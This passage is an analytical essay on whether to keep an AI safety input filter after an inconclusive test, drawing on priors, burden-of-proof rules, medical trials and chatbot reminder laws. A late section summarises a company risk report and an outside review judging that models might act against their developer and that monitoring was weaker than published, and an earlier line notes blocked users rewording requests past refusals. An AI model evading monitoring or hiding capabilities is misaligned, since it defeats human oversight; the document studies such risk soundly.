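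But the argument depends on how much work the defence adds for the attacker, and its supporters seldom measure that. For decades, organisations justified forced password changes by claiming that they made thieves take extra steps. When Zhang and colleagues measured those steps, they came to a few seconds of computing for about two accounts in five. The added work can also disappear once one attacker finds a way past the defence and publishes it. The filter's team could hire skilled testers and record how many hours they need to get a harmful output with the filter on and with it off. It should then give the successful methods to less skilled testers and time them too.

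## Keeping a mitigation because there is prior reason to think it works

The engineer can accept that many defences fail and still want to keep the input filter after its null result. The argument has three premises:

1. There is good reason to think the filter works, because its mechanism is credible or similar filters have worked.
2. The null result was weak evidence against it.
3. The filter costs little compared with the harm it may prevent.

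This null result was weak evidence. It lowered the engineer's belief that the filter halves the harm rate only from 70% to 66%, but a null result from a test with 3,800 prompts per arm would have lowered it to 11%.

The filter is also cheap compared with the damage it might prevent. It costs $200,000 a year and prevents $1 million of damage if it halves the harm rate from 2% to 1%. If the only other possibility is that it does nothing, keeping it is worth the money on average whenever the chance of a halving is above 20%. The engineer's 66% is well above that and the colleague's 17% is just below it, so their different priors lead them to opposite decisions from the same data. Higher stakes make this test easier to pass, perhaps too easy. If each harmful output did $10,000 of damage, a 0.2% chance of a halving would be enough, and almost any measure with a plausible story behind it would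 qualify. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good the reasons for the prior are.

### Where a prior comes from

One source is the mechanism, which usually depends on several claims all being true. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, sorted the failures of American social programmes by which step went wrong. The designers may have misunderstood what causes the problem, chosen a programme that doesn't act on the cause, or failed to deliver the programme properly. For the filter, the claims are that the harm comes from requests a filter could recognise, that this filter recognises them, and that every request passes through it. An engineer who is 80% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only 51% sure of all three. To be 70% sure of all three, the engineer would have to be about 89% sure of each.

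Results for similar measures are often a better guide. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) describes a large trial of propranolol in heart attack patients. Based on five European trials of related drugs, its planners assumed that propranolol would cut deaths by 28%, and their own trial then found that reduction. Because patients and treatments differ between trials, Spiegelhalter and colleagues still recommend expecting a smaller effect than earlier trials found, allowing for more uncertainty, or both. An engineer who has seen filters halve the harm rate on other products should expect a smaller effect on a product whose assistant already refuses nearly everything dangerous. The colleague can respond by citing published defences that failed.

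Both should also consider the base rate, the share of comparable measures that worked. Rossi's "iron law" is that the expected result of evaluating any large social programme is zero effect. He based it on two decades of evaluations, in which most job training, prisoner rehabilitation and new teaching methods had shown little or no benefit. Better-designed evaluations were even more likely to find no effect, because weaker ones counted improvements that would have happened anyway.

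Rossi listed exceptions to his law, including old-age pensions and Medicare, and defended it only as a statistical regularity. In *Iron Law Reconsidered* he complained that people often misunderstood and misused it. The record may also understate how often programmes work, since officials seldom pay to evaluate a programme that everyone is sure will work.

Technology companies have more precise figures because they test thousands of product changes on randomly chosen users. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published estimates of how many changes improve what they were meant to improve. The share was 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search team. In the two divisions that run about 80% of Spotify's experiments, around 12% succeed.

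These figures are a rough guide for a safety filter. The companies count success in different ways, and years of earlier work have left little to improve in their products. Spotify also tests many changes, such as new infrastructure, that nobody expects to improve the user's experience. But the figures do show how strong the engineer's other evidence must be. To raise the probability that the filter works from a base rate of 33% to 70%, that evidence must be nearly five times as probable if the filter works as it would be if the filter didn't. From a base rate of 10%, it must be 21 times as probable.

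An AI company can calculate a more relevant base rate from records of its own tests. The share of significant results includes false alarms and leaves out working mitigations whose effects the tests missed. In a comment on their paper, Kohavi gives a formula that corrects for both. Suppose the company has tested 50 mitigations with 80% power, and 20 showed a statistically significant reduction in harm. If a useless mitigation has a 2.5% chance of showing such a reduction, the share that really work is about (0.40 − 0.025) / (0.80 − 0.025), or 48%.

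### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

The engineer and the colleague may never agree on a prior, but they can check whether their disagreement affects the decision. Spiegelhalter and colleagues propose analysing the same data twice, once with a sceptical prior and once with an enthusiastic one. The sceptical prior is a bell curve centred on no effect, with a 5% chance that the benefit is larger than the one the trial was designed to detect. The enthusiastic prior has the same width but is centred on that benefit, which leaves a 5% chance that the treatment is useless or harmful. They recommend checking a promising result against the sceptical prior and a null result against the enthusiastic one. If even the person least inclined to believe the result would accept it, further testing is hard to justify.

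For the filter, the enthusiastic prior is centred on a benefit of 1 percentage point and the sceptical prior on zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The updated estimate is the average of the prior's centre and the observed benefit, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The filter is worth using if its benefit is at least 0.2 points. The table shows the results of this method for the real test and two hypothetical larger ones.

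| Prompts per arm | Harmful outputs, filter off and on | Sceptic's estimate (points) | Enthusiast's estimate (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.85 | They disagree |
| 4,000 | 80 and 60 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Both keep it |
| 5,000 | 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.18 | Both drop it |

None of the three results is statistically significant. Even so, whichever prior the team uses, one result justifies keeping the filter and another justifies dropping it. With the result of the real test, the decision still depends on the prior.

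Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied this method to a British trial of misonidazole, a drug that doctors hoped would make radiotherapy more effective. The drug caused nerve damage, and doctors decided it would be worth using for head and neck cancer only if it raised the share of patients whose tumour was under control after two years from 25% to 40%. By September 1981 the trial showed no significant difference, and the patients on the drug were doing slightly worse. The data would have lowered an enthusiast's estimate of the chance that the benefit was large enough from about 44% to 1.6%, and a sceptic's from about 4% to 0.1%. The Medical Research Council stopped the trial without using Bayesian methods, but both analyses support its decision.

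### How repeated null results wear down a prior

Several weak null results can together lower a prior substantially, even if one lowers it only slightly. Suppose the team runs ten independent tests of 400 prompts per arm and none is significant. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.83, so their combined ratio is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 0.16. The engineer's odds fall from 2.33 to 0.36, a probability of about 27%. Twelve null results would lower the probability to about 20%, at which point the filter is no longer worth keeping. The engineer would be wrong to dismiss each test as too small to matter and still claim 70% at the end.

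The calculation is wrong if the tests share a flaw. Suppose there is a 25% chance that this kind of test cannot detect the filter's effect, and the team uses it every time. Ten null results would lower the engineer's belief only to 46%, and no number of repeats could lower it below 37%. A different kind of test, such as one with disguised prompts, would be more useful than another hundred of the same. Even if this kind of test can detect the effect, rerunning the same 400 prompts adds much less information than writing new ones.

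The team must also count every test it ran. Even if the filter halves the harm rate, only about one test in five should reach significance, so a critic who ran fifty tests could easily find ten null results to report.

Counting null results also ignores their direction. If all ten tests produced 8 harmful outputs without the filter and 6 with it, the pooled result would be 80 and 60, as in the second row of the table. That result is less probable if the filter halves the harm rate than if it does nothing. But it is about four times as probable if the filter cuts the harm rate by a quarter as if it does nothing, and a cut of that size would still be worth $500,000 a year. Similarly, most of the trials of clot-dissolving drugs had non-significant results, but together they showed a clear benefit. The team should pool the counts whenever it has them.

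### Heart drugs with a trusted mechanism

In the 1980s, doctors had similar reasons for giving heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with many extra beats were about four times as likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively and had fewer side effects than older ones. DeMets and Friedman write in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that doctors widely believed such drugs saved lives, although earlier trials had not shown it.

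The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Its planners wanted 4,400 patients, enough for 90% power to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. Every patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where they received either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The planners chose a one-sided test because showing harm was not a main aim, but the safety monitoring board added a warning threshold for harm before the first patient enrolled.

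In April 1989, the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when only about 15% of the expected sudden deaths had occurred. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) and its final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), give results for these two drugs after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 1989: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
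| 1989: cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeat | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| 1991: deaths and cardiac arrests from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| 1991: those due to irregular heartbeat | 43 of 755 (5.7%) | 16 of 743 (2.2%) |

In the 1989 figures, the drugs caused about one additional death for every 22 patients who took them. They had suppressed the extra heartbeats in all of those patients, so the mistake was to assume that suppressing them would prevent deaths. The final report could not explain how the drugs killed people.

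Moricizine had seemed slightly beneficial in 1989, so the trial continued with that drug alone. This time the researchers also gave some patients a placebo during the first two weeks of treatment, when previously everyone had taken a drug. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo.

The engineer's argument would have favoured keeping these drugs. They had a credible mechanism, the earlier trials had not ruled out a benefit, and the pills cost little compared with a life. But the argument leaves out the possibility that a mitigation does harm. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman discuss nine trials in which a treatment proved harmful. Harm is common in product tests too. Dmitriev (2016) reports that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested significantly improved results, a third made no significant difference and a third made them significantly worse.

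A filter could also do harm, for example if blocked users reword their requests in ways that the assistant is less likely to refuse. Suppose the filter might raise the harm rate from 2% to 3%, which would add $1 million of damage a year. To justify the filter's cost, the chance that it halves the rate must be at least 20 percentage points higher than the chance that it raises it. An engineer who put the chance of halving at 70%, and divided the rest equally between no effect and harm, would still keep the filter, because 70% is 55 points higher than 15%. With Microsoft's even split between better, unchanged and worse, the expected benefit would be zero and the company should drop the filter.

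The filter's own test is somewhat reassuring here. Six harmful outputs in the filtered arm are about five times as probable if the true harm rate is 2% as if it is 3%. But the team sent each prompt only once, so it could not have seen any harm from users who reword their requests.

The planners of the propranolol trial also relied on prior evidence about heart drugs, and their prediction was right, so the arrhythmia trial doesn't show that trusted mechanisms usually fail. Their evidence came from trials that had counted deaths, while the case for encainide and flecainide relied on counts of irregular heartbeats. The engineer's prior is likewise more credible if it comes from evidence that other filters reduced harmful outputs than if it comes from the number of requests this filter blocks.

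### Who sets the prior

The people who know a mitigation best are often those who built it, and they have reasons to expect it to work. In *Bayesian methods in health technology assessment*, Spiegelhalter, Myles and colleagues (2000) warn that subjective priors tend to have predictable biases, and say that nobody should take a prior seriously unless its author states the evidence for it.

Before a trial of more intensive radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, researchers asked nine participating doctors what they expected. On average, the doctors gave an 8% chance that patients would do worse, and their median prediction was that the treatment would increase the share of patients free of disease after two years by 11 percentage points. Two of the doctors gave ranges that didn't overlap. The 1994 paper notes that the opinions of a trial's own investigators often resemble the enthusiastic prior.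 A team could therefore treat the builder's 70% as the optimistic end of a range.

Insiders may also give too little weight to past evidence. Before seeing any results from a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers, ten specialists gave on average a 26% chance that the therapy improved on standard radiotherapy enough to become routine. Earlier randomised trials had strongly suggested otherwise, though they used different doses. The new trial's early results closely matched those of the earlier trials. Even with the specialists' prior, the new results implied only a 0.4% chance of a worthwhile benefit.

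One remedy is to ask people with no stake in the mitigation whether they expect it to work. Outsiders can be wrong too; for example, experts expected AI to help far more novices complete the virus-construction tasks than it did. AI models could also provide forecasts cheaply, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models of the time without special training did no better than chance at choosing the more effective of two research ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites other studies in which models beat chance. Before relying on a model's forecasts, a company could check how well the model predicts the results of the company's own past tests.

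Another remedy is to write down the prior, and the reasons for it, before the test. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI researchers register predictions publicly, so that readers can distinguish them from explanations invented afterwards. It notes that AI conferences and journals don't require this, and that researchers in other fields who tried it found it slower and more stressful but still recommended it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) says AI experiments particularly need it, because researchers can rerun them at almost no cost with different prompts, models and settings until they get the result they want. Someone who wants to keep a filter could rerun its tests in this way, and so could someone who wants to remove it.

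People can still revise a forecast after registering it. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers registered forecasts of how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave with real users. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after improving their method, they filed a second set with the same hypotheses and scoring rule, and they did not look at the outcomes until the next day. They reported how both sets performed. The engineer could likewise revise the 70% before seeing the next result, as long as the old figure and the reason for the change stay on record.

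## Requiring proof of benefit, and who must supply it

After the null result, the engineer is 66% sure that the input filter halves the harm rate, and the colleague is 17% sure. Until someone runs a better test, the company has to decide whether to keep the filter on. It needs a burden of proof, which is a rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

The company could remove any filter that has not shown a statistically significant reduction in harm, or it could keep every filter until a non-inferiority test shows that removal would add less than 0.5 percentage points of harm. The results from the 800 prompts meet neither standard, so the company would remove the filter under the first rule and keep it under the second. The table shows how often each rule leads to the wrong decision when a test has 400 prompts per arm and the harm rate without the filter is 2%.

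| Rule | Chance of removing a filter that halves the harm rate | Chance of keeping a filter that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unless someone proves a benefit | 79% | 2.5% |
| Keep unless someone proves that removal is safe | About 1% | About 87% |

In a test this small, the choice of rule affects the decision far more than the data do. The company loses four times as much by removing a working filter as by keeping a useless one, so across many such filters, requiring proof of benefit would lose less only if fewer than about a fifth of them worked. The choice matters less in larger tests. With 9,700 prompts per arm, both rules would almost always keep the working filter. Requiring proof of benefit would remove the useless one 97.5% of the time, and the other rule would remove it 80% of the time.

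Many organisations put the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, who must show that a new measure helps or that an existing one can be removed. Two companies with identical assistants and test results could then make opposite decisions about a filter, only because one had already installed it.

### The case for demanding proof

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Since 1962, a company has had to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that its drug works. Before then, it had to show only that the drug was safe. Congress applied the new standard to drugs already on sale, and the FDA reviewed those it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. The FDA judged a drug ineffective if the manufacturer had not proved a benefit, so some of the 1,051 may have worked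 a little. Upjohn defended its antibiotic Panalba by pointing out how many doctors prescribed it, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success was not substantial evidence.

Without a demand for proof of benefit, safeguards accumulate. If the assistant's ten smaller safeguards did nothing, most of them would still survive a small test under the second rule in the table. Together, the ten would cost $500,000 a year that could have paid for something better. A team that already has a filter against some harm may also stop looking for another way to prevent it.

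Unproven measures can also lead people to take more risks. Suppose the assistant handles a million risky requests a year and, before the filter, 2% of them led to harmful outputs, or 20,000 a year. Managers believe the filter has halved that rate to 1%, so they let the assistant take on twice as many risky requests, expecting the total to remain 20,000. If the filter does nothing, the total will be 40,000.

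Some safety measures cause harm. From the 1940s, many childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that babies on their backs would choke on vomit. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert and colleagues (2005) worked out that a review of the evidence in 1970 would have found about three times the odds of sudden death in babies who slept on their fronts as in those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). They estimate that such a review might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK, where the advice lasted until around 1990. The advice was free and sounded cautious, which is probably why so few people asked for evidence.

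### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship. All twelve require companies to take a low-effort measure of this kind, which is to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

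Many of the laws also require repeated reminders. New York's law requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). California's law sets the same interval for users whom the company knows to be minors, and the notice must also remind them to take a break (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

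Reminders are meant to keep people from becoming too attached to chatbots. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York legislator Alex Bores argues that people start treating a chatbot as human even though they know it isn't, and that a reminder interrupts this.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree in an opinion paper that *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they cite several studies in which people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew that their companions weren't human. Some people confide in a chatbot because they think a machine won't judge them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. A reminder might therefore encourage the dependence it is meant to prevent. It might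 also distress someone who has nobody else to talk to. In the worst case, they warn, it could feed suicidal thoughts, because a user who sees that the companion can't be reached in this world may want to leave this world.

The paper reports no experiment that compared users who received reminders with users who didn't. Its best argument is that telling people what they already know is unlikely to change much. But Bores also expects the interruption itself to help, and a pause after three hours of conversation might do so regardless of the message. The argument that reminders cause harm has less support. It draws on research into the sadness some users feel about their companions, and on the final message of one young person who died by suicide. The risk is worth studying, but its size is hard to estimate from this evidence.

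Nobody has measured the benefit or harm of the reminders, and the laws make no one responsible for measuring them. Legislators adopted reminders without proof, and companies must send them whatever the evidence shows. In *Ask the expert*, an interview by Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo asks for research on how to word and time reminders. Colorado may give companies a reason to do some of this research. Its law also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors. Tobey and colleagues explain that, under rules the state's attorney general proposed in August 2026, regulators judging those measures would consider how effective they are and how well the company tested them.

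### Gross disproportion

British safety law instead puts the burden of proof on the employer. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal considered whether making the roadway secure had been "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. An employer may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

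The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still applies this test. Employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Employers may therefore have to adopt a measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE has no formula for the permitted ratio of cost to benefit, but expects it to rise with the risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular HSE has since withdrawn, called for a ratio of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that were nearly acceptable, and at least 10 for those bordering on intolerable.

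A ratio of 10 would make it almost impossible to justify removing the input filter by testing its effect. The company would have to show that the filter averts less than $20,000 of damage a year, a tenth of its cost, which means showing that it lowers the harm rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. That would take about 6 million prompts per arm, by the formula for non-inferiority tests. It would be far easier to show that there is little harm left to prevent. Suppose a new version of the assistant produced no harmful outputs in 15,000 representative prompts with the filter off. Its harm rate would then be at most about 0.02%, by the rule of three, so even a perfect filter could prevent no more than 200 harmful outputs a year, worth $20,000.

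HSE's guidance also favours evidence about the hazard, and allows weaker controls if the hazard turns out to be significantly less dangerous than people thought. Such cases would be exceptional, according to the withdrawn circular, which gave the examples of a substance that proves far less toxic and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Neither example involves an inconclusive test of the control itself.

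Employers sometimes use the ALARP argument to justify giving up a safety measure they already have. If a safety device on an oil platform breaks and the platform will close in a few years, the operator may calculate that repairing it would cost grossly more than the remaining benefit. The industry calls this "reverse ALARP", and Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) rejects it. The guidance's reasoning is that having the device must be good practice, because the operator installed it, and so repairing it must be too. The operator can do without the device only if the original reason for it no longer applies, for example because the hazard is gone.

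The rule is a sensible check on operators, who could otherwise let one device after another lapse as a platform aged. Its reasoning is weaker, because people install measures on a hunch or because everyone else has them. HSE warns that a universal practice is not necessarily a good one. Forced password changes, for example, were standard for decades. The rule also concerns arguments about cost, so it shouldn't stop a team from removing a measure when it has good evidence that the measure doesn't work.

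The precautionary principle, which comes from international environmental law, also favours protective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) defines it as the rule that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. The paper argues that the principle obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of human extinction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own, so a strong version of the principle would forbid both acting and not acting. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, chatbot reminders are a precaution that carries such risks. The principle is more useful when the harm is irreversible and the precaution's own drawbacks are small and well understood. It would support keeping an unproven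 filter against biological weapons much more strongly than keeping one against outputs that do $100 of damage each.

The British test may soon become less demanding. Fingleton (2025), *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, published by a government taskforce in November 2025, makes 47 recommendations for building nuclear power stations faster. One would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The change would be made through general health and safety law, so it could affect other industries too. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed substantially the same wording to the taskforce as the taskforce recommended.

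In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister, Shanks (2026), accepted the review's finding that the system is overly cautious. The government's response of 13 March 2026 supports all 47 recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). But Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. Ministers therefore seem likely to keep the phrase, although the taskforce wanted a different test. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that ministers expect to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

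Plain proportionality would change less than it seems to when nobody can detect a measure's effect. With a ratio of 1 instead of 10, the company could remove the filter by showing that its benefit is below 0.2 points, which takes 61,000 prompts per arm instead of 6 million. The original test used only 400 per arm, so the filter would still stay in place if the burden of proof remained with the company.

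### Steroids before premature birth

Demanding proof of benefit can lead to deaths if people apply the demand badly. Premature babies often die because their lungs are immature. In 1972 Graham Liggins and Ross Howie reported a randomised trial in New Zealand that tested betamethasone, a steroid that speeds up lung development, in 282 women likely to give birth early. Where the early labour was unplanned, 3.2% of the babies in the steroid group died soon after birth, compared with 15.0% in the control group.

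Other researchers then ran smaller trials with less clear results. The logo of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, shows the results of seven early trials. Only two found a statistically significant reduction in deaths, one of them the completed New Zealand trial, which supplied about half of the babies. In one of the other five, the death rate was marginally higher with steroids. Pooling all seven trials shows a clear reduction in deaths. In the steroid groups, 67 of 1,007 babies died (6.7%), compared with 120 of 1,004 in the control groups (12.0%), which is about one life saved for every 19 babies given steroids before birth. The pooled odds of death were 0.53 times as high with steroids (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.73).

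Doctors were slow to act on this. According to Cochrane, nobody published a systematic review of the trials until 1989, and most obstetricians hadn't realised how well the treatment worked. When the US National Institutes of Health held a conference on it in 1994, fewer than a fifth of American women who gave birth to very small premature babies were receiving steroids. Cochrane estimates that tens of thousands of babies probably suffered or died unnecessarily.

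Proof that the treatment worked existed by about 1980, so the demand for proof was not in itself the problem. Doctors who judged the trials one by one saw five of the seven fail to show a benefit, although the combined results showed that the treatment nearly halved deaths. Some doctors also had reasonable worries about infection and long-term effects. A rule that requires proof should therefore say who has to pool the evidence and how often. Otherwise a series of small trials with null results can block a good measure for years, as also happened with the clot-dissolving drugs.

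Proof from one setting may not hold in another, either. Althabe and colleagues (2015) tested a programme to increase the use of these steroids in parts of six low- and middle-income countries, in a trial with nearly 100,000 births. Among the smallest babies, the programme made no significant difference to deaths. Among all babies, the death rate within 28 days was statistically significantly higher where the programme ran (27.4 per 1,000) than where it didn't (23.9 per 1,000). A World Health Organization trial in 2020, in hospitals that could date pregnancies accurately and care for premature babies, again found that steroids saved lives. The safety team should be similarly careful about relying on a filter that someone else has proved on a different assistant.

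### Chesterton's fence and the reversal test

*The Thing* (1929), by the English writer G. K. Chesterton, contains the best-known argument that an existing measure deserves an easier test than a new one. A reformer comes across a fence on a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton replies that someone who doesn't see the use of the fence shouldn't remove it. The reformer may decide that it should go only after finding out why it is there.

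Chesterton's advice is good for a team with a null result. If the engineers built the filter to catch requests in cipher, reading the design notes would quickly show that plain English prompts were the wrong test. But Chesterton asks only that people understand a measure before they remove it. Microsoft met that condition when it dropped forced password changes, because it explained what they were for and why they no longer served that purpose well. The advice does harm if people treat it as a veto. Sometimes the builders have left and kept no notes, and if a team searches honestly and still can't find a purpose, that is some evidence that the measure doesn't have one.

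People also hold on to what they have for no good reason, which psychologists call status quo bias. In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although other students who could choose freely between the two split almost evenly.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a check for status quo bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity has to explain why the present level is the best one, and if they can't, they are probably biased. An engineer who objects to making a safety filter less strict should therefore be asked about making it stricter. If they object to that too, they may have a good reason, for example that a stricter filter would block too many harmless requests.

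When a filter can only be on or off, the question becomes whether the company would add it today on the same evidence. The colleague, at 17%, has to say no, but the engineer, at 66%, can say yes, so the engineer's case for keeping the filter doesn't depend on its already being there.

The colleague might still have grounds to keep the filter. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs and risks of making a change are legitimate reasons not to make it. On the colleague's figures, the filter's expected benefit is $170,000 a year, so removing it would save only $30,000 a year on average, and a few weeks of engineering work could use up the first year's saving. The filter may also be hiding a weakness in another safeguard. A company that had never installed the filter would instead have to pay to build it. HSE similarly does not always require old factories to add equipment that new ones must have,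 because fitting it afterwards costs more and an old factory has fewer years left to benefit.

An existing measure can therefore deserve some preference, but only as much as these reasons support. The economist Truman Bewley's rule for people who can't settle on one probability favors the status quo more strongly. For people who can, the fact that a measure is already in place should count for about as much as the cost of removing it plus the chance that it does something useful no one has noticed. That may be very little for a cheap software filter that the company can switch back on in a minute.

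### Keeping a measure without relying on it

A company can keep a mitigation without proof that it works and still not rely on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for thinking that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. For example, the company thinks the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they could hide, and it expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm if a model did misbehave.

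Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

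The reviewers gave the safeguards little credit, but that is not a reason to switch them off, since an unproven monitor may still catch something. As models become more capable, however, limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence, and Anthropic will need better evidence that its safeguards work. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of Anthropic's previous report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, partly because later evidence indicated that the model wasn't capable of it, but found the report's own evidence inadequate.

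The company with the input filter could divide the burden in the same way. Anyone who wants to remove the filter would have to show that removal is safe, and anyone who wants to rely on it would have to show that it works. Until someone does either, the company would keep paying $200,000 a year to run the filter, but managers would plan for 20,000 harmful outputs a year, the number they would expect without it. They would have no reason to accept riskier requests because of an unproven filter.

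## Weighing the cost of a mitigation against a benefit nobody has measured

Whoever bears the burden of proof, the company still has to ask whether the input filter is likely to prevent more damage than it costs. Under the expected-value rule, the company keeps the filter if

expected reduction in harm rate × exposures × damage per harm > cost.

Exposures are the occasions when the harm could happen, here the million risky requests a year. The expected reduction is the average of the possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. The engineer, who is 66% sure of a fall of 1 percentage point, expects a fall of 0.66 points and would keep the filter. The colleague, who is only 17% sure, expects a fall of 0.17 points and would drop it.

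A team that distrusts both estimates can work out how large the benefit would have to be. The break-even effect is the cost divided by exposures times damage per harm:

$200,000 / (1,000,000 × $100) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

The filter therefore breaks even if it prevents a tenth of the harm that the assistant would do without it. A test with 400 prompts per arm has only about 5.5% power to detect a benefit that small, barely more than the 5% chance that a useless filter produces a significant result. With 8 harmful outputs in the unfiltered arm, the difference would have reached significance only if the filtered arm had produced 1 or none. That is a fall of at least 1.75 percentage points, nearly nine times the break-even effect. Detecting the break-even fall of 0.2 points with 80% power would take about 73,000 prompts per arm, so a filter can easily be worth keeping without producing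 a significant result.

The company can count its requests and look up its computing bill, but $100 per harmful output is only an estimate. The table shows how the decision depends on that estimate.

| Damage per harmful output | Break-even effect (points) | Engineer, who expects 0.66 | Colleague, who expects 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.0 | Drop | Drop |
| $25 | 0.8 | Drop | Drop |
| $50 | 0.4 | Keep | Drop |
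| $100 | 0.2 | Keep | Drop |
| $200 | 0.1 | Keep | Keep |
| $1,000 | 0.02 | Keep | Keep |

If the damage is $10, even a perfect filter would only break even. The engineer would keep the filter if the damage is above about $30, and the colleague would keep it above about $118. If the team can agree that the damage is above $118, it can keep the filter without agreeing on whether the filter works.

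The damage figure should be an average that includes rare disasters. If one harmful output in 10,000 led to $1 million of damage, that alone would add $100 to the average, and the colleague would switch to keeping the filter.

### Claxton's argument against significance

The expected-value rule doesn't use the P value. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, defended leaving it out of health care decisions. A health service must either provide a treatment or not, and calling a difference "not significant" doesn't create a third option. If the service must choose now, it should choose the option with the higher expected net benefit, because any other choice gives up health or money on average. The uncertainty around that expectation matters to the separate decision of whether to collect more data.

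Suppose the company tests another filter that also costs $200,000 a year. With 200,000 prompts per arm, the harm rate falls from 2.0% to 1.9%. The result is statistically significant (P about 0.02), but the 0.1-percentage-point drop averts only $100,000 of damage, so the company should drop that filter. On the engineer's figures, it should keep the first filter, even though its P value was 0.6.

The argument has influenced how health economists work. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* lists Claxton's paper first among the underlying research. It also cites funding from NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to provide.

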